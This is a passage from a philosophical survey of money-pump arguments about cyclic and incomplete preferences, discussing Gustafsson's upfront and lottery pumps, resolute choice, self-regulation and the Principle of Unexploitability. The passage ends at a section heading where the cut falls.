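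Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes should count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Broome's rule instead distinguishes two outcomes if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. The rules give different results if some outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap. Broome's rule would then count two very different outcomes as the same, because no preference between them would be permitted. Gustafsson considers this a reason to favour his rule.

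His rule may have trouble with a coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra lump of sugar. If rationality requires her to be indifferent between cups she can't tell apart, she must be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. It should follow that she is indifferent between one lump and three, but she isn't. Gustafsson replies that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three and the cup with two doesn't.

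Under either rule, whether Maurice has cyclic preferences depends on whether it is rational to mind seeming cowardly. So no one can apply this requirement, which looks purely structural, without a view about what it is reasonable to care about.

The same issue comes up for pumps made of trades. Schick suggested that an agent might prefer A− to B but prefer B to having A− when she could have kept A. She would then refuse to pay in the upfront pump. Gustafsson's rule blocks this reply only if rationality requires her to be indifferent between having A− and having A− when she could have kept A. He argues that it does, as part of his case against resolute choice.

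Levy accepts that there must be a limit, but he doesn't think it saves the single-choice argument. He imagines an agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For her, C chosen over A differs from C chosen over B only in which option she rejected. Rationality requires her to treat these alike, so her preferences really are cyclic. But Levy says that C chosen over both A and B is a different outcome, and she may regard it differently. She might not prefer it to A, and then she can take A from the three and be content.

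It is hard to see why she should be allowed to care that she turned down both A and B to get C if she isn't allowed to care which of them she turned down. Maurice's fear of seeming cowardly does not justify the difference, because it already distinguishes the options when they come in pairs. Still, Levy has found a gap in the argument, and stipulating that she must choose does not fill it. Gustafsson also needs the premise that if C is the same option in both pairs, it is the same option when all three are available.

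### Whether a cycle needs time

Piper objects that a single choice cannot involve cyclic preferences. If Mr. S. chooses only once, Piper argues, he cannot already prefer another option to the one he takes. His choice shows only which job he likes best. He could rank all three jobs at once, perhaps with some of them tied, but no such ranking is a cycle. Even if the department head asked him to pick one of the six possible orders for the three jobs, any order he picked would be transitive, meaning that if it puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z.

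In Piper's view, Mr. S. can have cyclic preferences only if he makes conflicting choices on different occasions. If so, his choices are spread over time, and the replies that Gustafsson called irrelevant become relevant again. Mr. S. can notice the pattern in his earlier choices and stop, as Schick suggested, or he can make a resolution and keep to it, as Edward McClennen proposed.

Piper says this argument assumes the theory of revealed preference, according to which people's choices reveal what they prefer. She attributes the theory to Davidson and his co-authors and has argued against it elsewhere. She says anyone who rejects it must explain how Mr. S. could choose one job while most preferring another he had not previously chosen.

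But a person with cyclic preferences doesn't most prefer another job, because she has no most preferred job. People also seem to have many preferences they have never acted on. For example, the candidate could read the three contracts and tell the dean, before signing anything, that a professor's rank is worth more to her than $500 a year but less than $1,000. The democrat is an even clearer case. If everyone votes at the same moment, one pile of ballots contains all three majorities. Counting them may take an hour, but the majority for C over A exists as soon as the majority for A over B does.

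Even a theorist who ties preference to choice could consider what the candidate would choose if the dean offered her each pair, not just what she has already chosen. All three facts about what she would choose can be true at once. Piper's objection therefore works only against people who think a preference must be revealed by an actual choice.

### What the single choice takes for granted

In 2016 the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou raised a different problem, which remains even if the candidate does prefer something else to whatever she signs. Calling her choice irrational requires the premise that it is irrational to end up with one option when you could have had another that you prefer. This premise is usually harmless for people with orderly preferences, but if the candidate's preferences are cyclic, it implies that anything she could do is irrational. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences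 can be rational will not accept it, so an argument that starts from it begs the question.

Andreou made this charge against the money-pump argument itself when it is read, as it commonly is, as resting on the same premise. On that reading, the trades are a complicated distraction. Gustafsson had also noticed that the trades were superfluous and concluded that the direct argument was better. Andreou concluded that the money-pump argument should be read more charitably, with a less controversial starting point.

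She also points out that even if every option is irrational for the candidate, the candidate's preferences are to blame only if a rational agent can never face a choice in which every option is irrational. A rational agent may face such a choice. Suppose someone offers to pay you any sum you name. Whatever you name, you could have had more, so the Maximization Rule forbids every answer, although there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less. Gustafsson could reply that his argument is about choices from a finite list, where only a cycle can make the rule forbid every option. But that doesn't answer Andreou's main charge, because the dispute is about cycles.

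The single choice reveals a defect in the candidate's preferences, at least if her preferences between pairs still hold when she sees all three contracts. People want their preferences to guide them to something they can take and be satisfied with, and hers cannot do this. She can discover the defect without a scheming dean, and being free to keep A doesn't help her avoid it. A defender of cyclic preferences will dispute whether it makes her irrational.

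That defender might find it harder to dismiss a case in which she pays. He can say that there is nothing wrong with having A when she would rather have C, and still agree that she shouldn't pay $20 for A when she could have had it for nothing. Gustafsson bases his later argument on the Principle of Unexploitability, which rules out only the payment. This premise is weaker than the one in the single-choice argument, but it needs a sequence of offers, so the argument is again open to the reply that a sensible agent would plan to refuse them and stick to the plan.

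## Refusing trades by plan when preferences are cyclic

The candidate could decide before the first offer to refuse all three, and then do so. Edward McClennen defended this kind of choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent considers all the outcomes she could reach, picks one worth choosing, and follows a path to it. The naive chooser who set out for B and ended up with A− began in the same way, but a resolute agent stays on the path even when the dean offers her something she prefers.

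Someone with cyclic preferences may have trouble finding an outcome worth choosing. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if a rational choice from the whole set is possible, and vicious if it isn't. The candidate's cycle is benign under the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which lets her pick any of the three jobs, but vicious under the Maximization Rule, which leaves her no job she can rationally choose and stick to. McClennen avoided the problem by assuming that a reasonable way of evaluating options always leaves at least one acceptable, which makes every cycle benign. Rabinowicz also reports Sobel's worry that even a benign cycle may not be enough. As the candidate becomes convinced she is about to settle on A, C may start to look more attractive, and something similar may happen whichever job she settles on.

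### What each plan costs

Suppose she settles on A. In the upfront pump, the dean invites her to pay $20 and keep A, then offers B for A, then C for A. If she is certain to refuse C at the end, the first two offers are easy to refuse, because she prefers A to A− and A to B. The third is harder to refuse, because no more offers will follow and she prefers job C to job A.

She could aim for one of the other jobs, but this only moves the problem to a different offer:

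| Planned outcome | Where she goes against a preference | What she passes up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Offer 3 | C, which she prefers to A |
| C | Offer 2 | B, which she prefers to C |
| B | Offer 1 | A−, which she prefers to B |

She can avoid paying in three ways, but each requires her to act against one of her preferences. She can follow her preferences at every offer, given what she expects to do later, only by paying the $20.

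Whether the plan to keep A is rational depends on what happens to her preference for C once she adopts the plan. McClennen's own view is unclear. In 2000, Rabinowicz took McClennen's 1990 book to mean that adopting a plan changes the agent's evaluations, but in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014) he suggested with some hesitation that McClennen thinks the commitment overrides a preference the agent still has. McClennen wrote in 1997 that the best account would probably combine several ideas, and that he had not yet worked out one he found fully satisfactory. Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and argues that none of them answers the money-pump argument.

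### Acting against the preference

In the simplest version, the candidate still prefers C at offer 3 but refuses it because that was the plan. Gustafsson calls this the Counter-Preferential Approach. He objects that the descriptions of A and C are supposed to include everything she cares about, so if she has taken all of it into account and prefers C, nothing else could count in favour of A.

The best defence of this approach comes from David Gauthier, who compares following the plan with never having made it. Without a plan, the candidate would have paid at the first offer and ended up with A−. She prefers A to A−, so she does better by sticking to the plan, even though C would be better still. McClennen's justification is similar. In a passage quoted in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), he describes resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present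 self and his relevant future selves". On Rabinowicz's reading, McClennen thinks the plan has to be a reasonable compromise that benefits all of the selves, and that a later self needn't follow it merely because an earlier self adopted it. The candidate's plan seems to meet this condition, since she prefers A to A− at every stage.

Gustafsson replies, following Michael Bratman, that this is a good reason to adopt the plan but not to carry it out. By offer 3 she has already avoided paying, and A− is no longer an option. She can now have A or C, and she prefers C.

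A resolute agent will answer that people who reason like this never reach offer 3, because they foresee what they would do there and pay at offer 1. Gustafsson's reply is unlikely to persuade her, because it assumes decision-tree separability, which she rejects. But her plan has another weakness, which Gustafsson points out in discussing a different version of resolute choice. A plan is usually meant to protect something the agent wanted when she made it. For example, someone who resolves in the morning to stay sober that night already prefers to stay sober. But the resolute agent never preferred A to C. Even before the first offer, she would rather have refused twice and then taken C than refused three times.

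### Changing the preference

In the Revision Approach, adopting the plan changes her preferences. Once she has decided to keep A, she prefers it to A−, B and C, so she no longer wants to accept the later offers.

She avoids paying, but she now prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, the same transitive ranking as her colleague's. Gustafsson says that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to keep her money, the money-pump argument has succeeded. Even if the change is temporary and she prefers C to A again after the dean leaves, she is safe only while her preferences aren't cyclic.

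Gustafsson also objects that this changes the decision problem. The candidate can now refuse the first offer with or without changing her preferences, but the decision tree for the upfront pump has no branch for changing them. We could add one, but we could also suppose that changing her preferences would mean a week of bad sleep, which she would pay $50 to avoid. She would then rather pay the dean $20, as in the original pump.

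Rabinowicz rejects this kind of objection because a resolute agent "is not a robot". He argues that she makes a new decision at each offer and could abandon the plan at any of them, so planning doesn't add a separate move at the start. This seems right about a person who still wants C and refuses it, but it is less convincing about someone whose preferences change when she adopts the plan, because that change happens before the first offer and isn't shown in the tree.

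His point also doesn't help a third version, the Constraint Approach, on which agents can't depart from a plan once they have adopted it. Gustafsson compares this to Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied. Being tied up is an extra option that the candidate doesn't have. Ordinary planning doesn't provide it, since people can still break their plans.

### Counting the plan as part of the outcome

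Perhaps the candidate cares about keeping to her plans. McClennen once described this as a second-order preference for steadfastness, one level above her preferences about jobs. Gustafsson thinks it belongs with her other preferences, because expected utility theory is about what an agent prefers all things considered. On this view, which he calls the Fine-Grained Approach, she chooses at offer 3 between having A after keeping to her plan and having C after breaking it. She can prefer the first, even though she prefers C to A when no plan is involved.

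Gustafsson thinks this preference is irrational because whatever reasons she had for making the plan no longer apply at offer 3, and having made it is not itself a reason to follow it. He admits that this is a claim about what people may reasonably care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not include.

The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which it seems reasonable to care about options that are no longer open. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just choose one. After the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although nothing has changed except that the coin has been tossed. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

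A defender of resolute choice could say the same about steadfastness, since many people mind breaking a resolution. If the candidate minds it enough, she can refuse C without acting against her preferences. But then she escapes as Maurice did when he counted cowardice as part of staying at home. Her options at offer 3 are no longer the plain A and C of her cycle. Her escape doesn't show that an agent with cyclic preferences over the full outcomes could do the same.

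She might instead have a strong dislike of paying for things she could have kept for free. Gustafsson considers the last offer in the dean's original series, where she holds B and can pay to get A back. By then she can no longer keep A for free, whatever she does. He thinks she should treat that loss as a sunk cost and choose between A− and B on their merits.

In the upfront pump, she can object that A isn't lost yet, since she still holds it when the dean asks for $20 and can avoid paying for it by refusing. Gustafsson answers that her dislike of paying for A has no effect after she refuses, because neither of the remaining offers would make her pay for A. She would therefore take C at offer 3 and B at offer 2. At offer 1 she knows that she won't keep A, so he thinks she should already regard it as lost, in which case she has no reason to mind paying for it.

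This is harder to accept than his point about the original series. According to the Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational for her to follow the plan of paying, because she could follow the plan of refusing everything. It is odd to add that it would also be irrational for her to mind paying on that ground. Gustafsson can say that her cyclic preferences put her in this position, which is what he set out to show. But someone who hasn't yet accepted that conclusion may think it sensible to dislike such payments.

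### Self-regulation

Arif Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017) offers a defence that doesn't require the candidate to turn down C at the end. Its PhilArchive abstract describes a general approach to sequential choice that protects people with cyclic preferences from the newer money pumps. Gustafsson calls this approach self-regulation. The agent first asks which outcomes she would choose if she could pick directly from the outcomes of all available plans. Then, if she can, she avoids any option that might lead, through rationally permitted later choices, to an outcome she would not have chosen.

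In the upfront pump, paying the $20 leads to A−, the one outcome that the Uncovered-Choice Rule forbids, so she refuses. If she then follows her preferences, she takes B at the second offer. She ends up with B instead of A, but she hasn't paid the $20. By refusing to pay, she goes against her preference for A− over B.

Gustafsson's main objection is that his proof that she should pay still applies. At offer 1 she can predict that refusing will leave her with B, and she prefers A−. He discusses two replies by Ahmed. The first is that self-regulating agents don't lose money, even if the proof shows that they are irrational. Gustafsson says this is beside the point, because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are rational, not whether they lose money. The second is that the agent should take her later choices as given and choose an option whose outcome she would have picked from the outcomes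 of all the available plans. Gustafsson objects that this is practically self-regulation again, so it assumes what Ahmed needs to show. But a similar complaint applies to the proof, which assumes that she should choose between A− and B by asking which she prefers, whereas a self-regulating agent also asks whether she would have picked either at the outset.

### A pump with a lottery

Gustafsson's other response is a pump that works even on agents who use self-regulation. Self-regulation rules out an option only if the agent has an alternative that avoids the problem, so the exploiter must ensure that she has no such alternative. Cantwell's three doors ensure this, but they may leave her with a soured version of a job she didn't start with. Gustafsson solves this by having her start with a gamble over all three jobs.

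Suppose the university will decide by lottery which contract the candidate gets, with a one in three chance of each. (Gustafsson produces these chances from two independent events, with probabilities of one third and one half.) Before the draw, the dean offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her a swap for $40 after the draw. If she has drawn A he will offer C, if she has drawn B he will offer A, and if she has drawn C he will offer B.

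One minus sign stands for $20 and two stand for $40. We assume that $40 is too little to reverse any of her preferences between jobs.

| What she does | If she draws A | If she draws B | If she draws C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both offers (G1) | A | B | C |
| Pays before the draw (G1−) | A− | B− | C− |
| Refuses, then swaps after the draw (G2) | C−− | A−− | B−− |

After the draw, she will accept the swap whatever she has drawn, because she prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C, even at a cost of $40. So before the draw, she is in effect choosing between G1− and G2. Both give her an equal chance of each job, but G1− costs her $20 and G2 costs her $40, so she prefers G1−.

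She wouldn't have picked either of them at the start, because G1 gives her the same chances for free. But to get G1 she would have to refuse the swap later, and she knows she will accept it. Since she can't avoid an outcome she would have rejected, self-regulation doesn't rule out either option. So she follows her preference and pays the $20, although she could have kept her place in the lottery for free by refusing twice. Like the upfront pump, this one doesn't depend on the assumption that she would still trust herself after an irrational choice.

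Gustafsson ranks G1 above G2 by matching each job with the soured version of the same job. The candidate could instead compare the gambles draw by draw. Whichever contract she draws, she prefers what G2 gives her to what G1 gives her, so she might conclude that G2 is better. Gustafsson notes that both methods rest on plausible principles, and that no one with the candidate's preferences can satisfy both principles. Comparing draw by draw wouldn't save her money, because she would refuse to pay $20 before the draw and then pay $40 after it, for the same chance of each job that she started with. She could at least say that she had swapped the job she drew for one she liked better.

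A resolute candidate could keep G1 by refusing both offers. But whichever job she drew, once she had seen the result she would have to turn down a swap she wanted.

### Whether rationality requires resolve

Rabinowicz agrees that being resolute would save the candidate, as long as her cycle is benign, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. He sees resoluteness as a form of self-control over time. People have it to different degrees, can improve it with training, and usually have more of it over short periods than long ones. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* likewise describes psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem for resolute choice. For Rabinowicz, whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when she makes it. If she can't control what she will do later, she has to take that into account, but it doesn't make her present decision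 irrational.

Rabinowicz proposes a compromise he calls wise choice. The agent sets aside any plan she expects she would abandon and chooses among the rest. If the candidate trusts herself to refuse C at the last offer, she can adopt the plan of keeping A. If she doesn't, she has to set that plan aside, and she may do best to pay the $20. Rabinowicz thinks she can be rational in either case.

In his 2014 paper he adds that deciding on offers jointly is much harder when they are spread over time than when they come all at once, which strengthens his advice that people who decide piecemeal had better avoid cyclic preferences. Gustafsson wants the stronger conclusion that such preferences are irrational for everyone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's joint paper on the upfront pump left open whether that conclusion holds.

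If Rabinowicz is right, the candidate can leave the dean's office with A and $20 without having been irrational. But she will have just turned down C, which she preferred to A and could have had for free. Her colleague needs no self-control to keep A, because he never preferred C. An agent that merely can't rank some of the options, unlike the candidate, may be able to turn one down without rejecting something it prefers.

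## Incomplete preferences and losses that are permitted but not required

An agent with incomplete preferences can pay for something it could have kept for free, although its preferences don't require it to. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) discusses someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and does not want to judge either at least as preferred as the other. Suppose she holds a contract with a law firm, A, and a recruiter offers to swap it for a seat in an orchestra, B. If she accepts, he then offers to swap B for A−, the law contract less a $20 fee. She prefers A to A−, but $20 is too little to settle a choice between two careers, so she has a preferential gap between A− and B as well as between A and B.

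If she refuses the first swap, she keeps A. If she accepts it and refuses the second, she ends with B, which she doesn't consider worse than A. If she accepts both, she has paid $20 for the contract she started with. At each step she can accept or refuse, because neither choice means giving up something she prefers.

Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to *Introduction* (1997), Chang's opening essay in a collection on incomparable values. It works only because the gap remains after the fee is charged, whereas indifference would become a preference. Gustafsson notes that if making an option even slightly worse always removed the gap, someone could replace all their indifference with gaps and be no easier to exploit. It would then make no practical difference whether preferences were complete.

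### Four kinds of pump

The difference between this pump and the dean's upfront pump is in what rationality says about each step. Gustafsson distinguishes four kinds of pump, building on a distinction that he and Nicolas Espinoza drew in 2010:

| Kind of pump | What is true of going along with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing | Rationality requires it at every step | The upfront pump, for the candidate with cyclic preferences |
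| Permitting | Rationality permits it at every step | The dean's original offers, for a naive chooser who aims for B |
| Non-prohibiting | It is not irrational at any step | The recruiter's two swaps, at first sight |
| Non-forcing | It is not irrational at any step, and at some step it is not required | The dean's original offers to the naive chooser, and the recruiter's two swaps |

The kinds overlap. Every forcing pump is also permitting, and every permitting pump is also non-prohibiting.

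Gustafsson distinguishes permitting from non-prohibiting pumps because he thinks that when someone has a gap in their preferences between two options, rationality neither permits nor forbids choosing either. Chang's example of a judge who must award a piano prize to Anastice or Beatrice for musical talent suggests why one might think this. If their talent can't be compared, Chang argues, the judge can't justify giving the prize to one over the other. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, assumes instead that when there are two options and only betterness matters, you ought to choose one if and only if it is better. It follows that if neither is better, you may choose either. This disagreement does not affect the pump, because Gustafsson and Broome agree that neither choice is forbidden.

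An exploiter can't rely on a non-forcing pump. If the clarinettist tossed a coin at each step, she would keep A half the time, end with B a quarter of the time, and pay the $20 only in the remaining quarter. When she ends with B, the recruiter has exchanged a seat in an orchestra for a law contract, which he may not want. He could do better against a coin-tosser by continuing to alternate the offers and charging another $20 each time she went back to law, until the fees were large enough to make her prefer the orchestra. But she could also refuse every offer without going against her preferences.

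### Offers that come as a surprise

Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, used a money pump against a related view, Chang's claim that two things can be "on a par", or comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Peterson's central premise is that value guides choice. You may not choose the less valuable of two things, but you may choose either if they are equally valuable or on a par. He argues that someone who accepts this and a few other plausible premises can be exploited.

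In Peterson's pump, each offer takes the agent by surprise. The reason, according to *Clumps and Pumps*, a reply to Peterson, is that it might be irrational to start a series of choices that you know will make you worse off. But surprising the agent breaks the rule that the agent must know the whole series in advance. Gustafsson objects that Peterson's case for accepting the first trade assumes that the agent treats that trade as the only one. An agent who looks ahead may have a reason to refuse it.

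Peterson also used the argument against Nien-he Hsieh's proposal that values come in clumps and that the things within a clump are unranked. Peterson assumes that nothing belongs to more than one clump, because otherwise a pump would be trivial to construct. But that assumption makes the recruiter's swaps hard to set up. If A and B share a clump, and B and A− share a clump, then A and A− also share one, so A is not better than A−. *Clumps and Pumps* concludes that Peterson's argument against clumps fails.

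Even if the clarinettist may accept each swap, it doesn't follow that anything is wrong with her preferences. She could adopt an extra rule, such as never accepting a soured version of something she has given up. She would then refuse the second swap and end with B. Following this rule never requires her to act against her preferences, whereas the candidate with cyclic preferences could avoid paying only by acting against one of hers. Gustafsson acknowledges that extra requirements of this kind may block a non-forcing pump. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) argues that decision theory should make room for such agents, and suggests that they might avoid pumps by committing to plans or taking their past choices into account.

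### Which choice was irrational?

Suppose the clarinettist has no such rule and accepts both swaps, knowing in advance what she will be offered. By the Principle of Unexploitability, she has done something irrational. Gustafsson uses the Principle of Rational Decomposition to locate the irrationality. Under this principle, if an agent whose beliefs and preferences are not irrational makes a sequence of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, then at least one of those choices is irrational.

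He argues that a rule against the whole sequence would give her no practical guidance. If neither swap was irrational, and nothing was wrong with her beliefs or preferences at any moment, then there was no moment at which she should have done something different, and she can only choose at particular moments. If the rule forbids the last step because it completes the sequence, then that step is an irrational choice, and the sequence contains one, as the principle requires.

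Two acts can be wrong together although neither is wrong alone. Suppose either of two pills would cure your headache, but taking both would make you ill, which would be worse than the headache. Gustafsson replies that such examples work only if the two acts belong to a single choice. If you decide about the pills one at a time, you know whether you have taken the first when you decide about the second.

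Rabinowicz proposed a different counterexample in 2012. He treats a person with incomplete preferences as undecided between several complete rankings. The clarinettist might be undecided between these two:

- B first, then A, then A−
- A first, then A−, then B

The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−. Rabinowicz therefore says that neither swap is irrational by itself, but that making one after the other is, because both rankings put A above A−.

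Gustafsson objects that the agent could accept the first swap on this basis only by ignoring what might come next. To avoid this objection, Rabinowicz suggested a version of the case in which she is confident, but wrong, that she will keep B. Gustafsson answers that the irrationality of the sequence still never guides her away from it. This answer will persuade only someone who already thinks that a requirement of rationality must be able to guide a choice. Rabinowicz could say that such a requirement is sometimes just a standard for judging what a person has done.

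Broome's view of such cases suggests another way to describe the clarinettist's mistake. He discusses a student of Sartre's in wartime France who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French in Britain. Broome argues that the only reason neither option is clearly better is that "better" is vague, much as it can be vague whether one colour is redder than another. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a statement is definitely true if and only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise.

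If the clarinettist's gap is vagueness of this kind, every way of making it precise gives her an orderly ranking of A, A− and B. No such ranking can put B at least as high as A, A− at least as high as B, and A above A−. So on every precise ranking one of the two swaps was a mistake, the first on some rankings and the second on others. She therefore definitely made a mistake, but neither swap was definitely the mistake. This partly vindicates the Principle of Rational Decomposition, though knowing it would not have helped her when she was deciding.

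Gustafsson looks for the irrational choice without appealing to vagueness, and concludes that she should refuse the first swap as a precaution. Looking back, she has reason to regret that swap, in which she turned down A, but not the second, in which she turned down only B. He considers a forward-induction argument against the second swap, in which she assumes that her earlier choice was rational. Giving up A could be rational only if she kept B, so she should now keep B. He replies that she can no longer get A, so whether it was rational to give it up is no longer her concern.

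If he is right, the clarinettist keeps A and pays nothing, and the recruiter's two swaps give no reason to call her preferences irrational. Under the Principle of Rational Decomposition, we should look for a fault in her beliefs, preferences or choices, and according to this argument the fault is in a choice.

### Endless offers

The recruiter's swaps meet the walking-away test for exploitation, because A is what she began with. She could also lose out in a way this test doesn't cover. Suppose he lets her pick either contract and then offers to exchange it for a soured version of the other, B− if she picked A or A− if she picked B. Either way, she may then take an option that is worse than the one she just turned down. But if she came in with A and leaves with B−, it is hard to say who has exploited her, as with Cantwell's three doors.

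Gustafsson rejects the simpler test, on which taking B− when she could have had B is bad enough, no matter who profits. His reason is that any agent who prefers more money to less fails this test in the endless series of rising cash sums.

Some philosophers have used such a series to argue that money pumps prove too much. Each offer seems worth accepting, but an agent who accepts them all ends up paying a fee. If rationality required accepting them all, an agent who conformed perfectly to expected utility theory would be a money pump. Gustafsson argues that rationality can't require this. If it did, the agent would foresee at the first offer that it would accept all the others and lose money, while refusing would leave it with what it had. So it should refuse the first offer, which contradicts the requirement to accept them all.

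Gustafsson needs a further principle to show that accepting every offer isn't even permitted. Under this principle, choosing one option over another is irrational if rational later choices could then lead to something worse than every outcome that rational choices could lead to from the other option. Accepting the first offer would violate the principle if accepting all the rest were permissible, because the agent might end up paying the fee, whereas refusing would leave it no worse off than at the start. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne claimed in 2004 that an agent who can't bind itself or influence its later choices must accept every offer. Gustafsson says his argument doesn't assume that the agent can do either.

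It is harder to say when the agent should stop. A rule of always stopping at once would fail if the exploiter began by asking for a payment to go away that was slightly smaller than the final fee, because an agent following the rule would pay it. Gustafsson suggests discarding any reason for choosing that the agent wouldn't still find compelling later. This rules out a plan to stop after a trillion offers, because at the trillionth offer the agent would have no reason not to go on for another trillion. He thinks that keeping what one started with does have a compelling rationale. This is a strange recommendation for an agent whose only aim is more money, but it does avoid exploitation. The agent could also decide at random, with a tiny probability of stopping at each offer, as long as it would really stop when that outcome came up.

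The endless series counts against the simpler test, but it doesn't rule out narrower principles. Gustafsson adopts one, citing work by Broome from 1999 and 2000. On this principle, it is irrational in a problem with two choices to turn down A at the first choice and end up with A−, even if you didn't have A to begin with. He uses this principle to argue that the clarinettist should refuse the first swap. So this part of his case against incomplete preferences relies on something broader than the wrongness of giving an exploiter something for nothing.

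### Switching and staying

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* considers a comparative principle that the endless series also doesn't refute. Under this principle, a sequence of choices that you know will end in something worse than you could have had is less rational than a sequence without this flaw. Every sequence in the endless series has the flaw, so none of them counts as less rational than another.

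The paper argues that this principle is nonetheless false, because it conflicts with two others. The first, which is close to the Principle of Rational Decomposition, is that two sequences of choices can differ in rationality only if some of their individual choices do. The second is that, where only the value of the options matters, one option can be more rational than another only if some difference between the options now available favours it.

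The conflict appears when we compare two afternoons with the recruiter. On the first, he lets the clarinettist choose between the law contract with a small bonus and the plain orchestra contract. She takes the orchestra contract, and he offers to swap it for the plain law contract. On the second, he lets her choose between the plain law contract and the orchestra contract with a small bonus. She takes the law contract, and he offers to swap it for the plain orchestra contract.

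On both afternoons her last choice is between the same two plain contracts. If she switches, she ends up with a worse version of something she turned down, so by the comparative principle switching is less rational than staying. Her first choice is the same whether she then switches or stays, so the difference in rationality must come from her second choice. She therefore has more reason to choose the orchestra on the first afternoon and law on the second, even though the two contracts haven't changed.

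One could avoid the money pump by letting the agent's past options influence her choice. The paper replies that this would be like finishing a canal just because you have already paid for half. It accepts that she may use the contract she turned down as a tie-breaker, since neither available contract is better than the other, but denies that rationality requires this. It concludes that she can money-pump herself without being any less rational for it.

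Gustafsson can't easily explain why switching would be worse than staying either. He could blame the first choice, or the incomplete preferences, but both are the same whether she switches or stays. In the recruiter's original series, he has to say that a clarinettist who accepts the orchestra seat and happily keeps it has made the same mistake as one who goes on to pay $20.

The paper supports its conclusion with a game. One player picks A or B, and the other decides whether to stay with that choice or switch to a worse version of the other option. Both players have preferential gaps between the A options and the B options, so whatever one does, the other has no preference between her two moves. But if the second player switches, both end up with something worse than they could have had. Gustafsson objected to comparing a single agent to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma because those players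 have different preferences, but the players in this game don't have to. He could still say that a single agent's later self sees what her earlier self did and so could easily coordinate with her by staying, but that shows only that she can avoid the loss, not that she is required to.

### Sugar that makes no difference to the taste

Someone without preferential gaps can also be free to lose money in this way. In another version of Gustafsson's coffee example, the drinker cares only about taste. She is now indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but she still prefers three to one. Her preferences are complete and contain no cycle of strict preferences, but they aren't transitive, because she isn't indifferent between one lump and three.

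If she has three lumps, she may swap them for two, and then two for one, since she doesn't mind either swap. She would then pay a few cents to get three lumps back. Her preferences require only the last trade, so this pump is non-forcing too. The upfront pump doesn't work on her either, because it depends on a final trade that the agent strictly prefers to make. Her final trade would be from three lumps to two, which she doesn't mind but doesn't strictly prefer.

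A single indifference doesn't always protect the agent. Suppose the candidate in the dean's office still prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. The dean offers to let her keep A for $20. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, then for C with a small bonus, and finally for C alone. The series ends when she accepts an offer. At the last offer, she might keep A or take C. She would therefore accept C with the bonus at the third offer, because refusing might leave her with plain C and couldn't get her anything she prefers. She prefers B to C with the bonus, so she would take B at the second offer. She prefers A less $20 to B, so she pays the $20 at the start.

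The coffee drinker is indifferent in two places, so this design doesn't work on her. In 2010 Gustafsson proposed offering people like her gambles instead. Suppose a wheel stops on red, blue or green, and she can have one of three tickets:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

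Ticket 1 gives her a cup she prefers to ticket 2's if the wheel stops on red, and a cup she likes equally well on the other colours, so she should prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. She should likewise prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3 because of the cups they give her on green, and ticket 3 to ticket 1 because of the cups they give her on blue. These preferences are cyclic, and the upfront pump works on them. But if the colours are equally likely, all three tickets give her the same chance of each cup, which is a reason to doubt that she should have these preferences.

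Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the principle behind these comparisons but raises two problems for applying it. First, the agent has to think every colour is possible, and nobody else can decide this for her. If she is certain the wheel will never stop on red, the cycle disappears. Second, her preferences may depend on what happens. Mongin imagines a climber who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. If he is in excellent shape, three Alpine climbs will be equally dull, and if he is in poor shape, they will be equally horrendous. He will prefer the highest to the lowest only if his fitness is in between, and even then he will be indifferent between neighbouring heights. If his fitness determines which climb each ticket gives him, he has a strict preference in only one of the comparisons, and there is no cycle.

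Mongin argues that using a coloured wheel doesn't remove the problem, because the climber's fitness is uncertain whichever colour comes up. Gustafsson could reply that a climb in good shape and the same climb in poor shape are different outcomes, since his descriptions of outcomes include everything the agent cares about. He would then have to construct gambles over these more detailed outcomes. Mongin concludes only that the argument is limited in scope, which seems fair.

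A simpler method, which Gustafsson credits to McClennen, is to put prices on the cups. Suppose one lump is free, two cost five cents and three cost ten. The coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so she prefers the cheaper cup in each pair. But she would gladly pay ten cents to have three lumps instead of one. The prices have turned her indifference into a cycle of strict preferences, so the upfront pump can force her to pay.

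This assumes that a small price always breaks a tie, and someone who doubts that preferences must be transitive may doubt this too. For example, a traveller might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference behaves just like a preferential gap, so any pump that can force the clarinettist to pay can be adapted to force the traveller to pay. The recruiter's two swaps can't do this, because she can refuse the first one and keep A.

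## The argument that incomplete preferences can be forced into a loss

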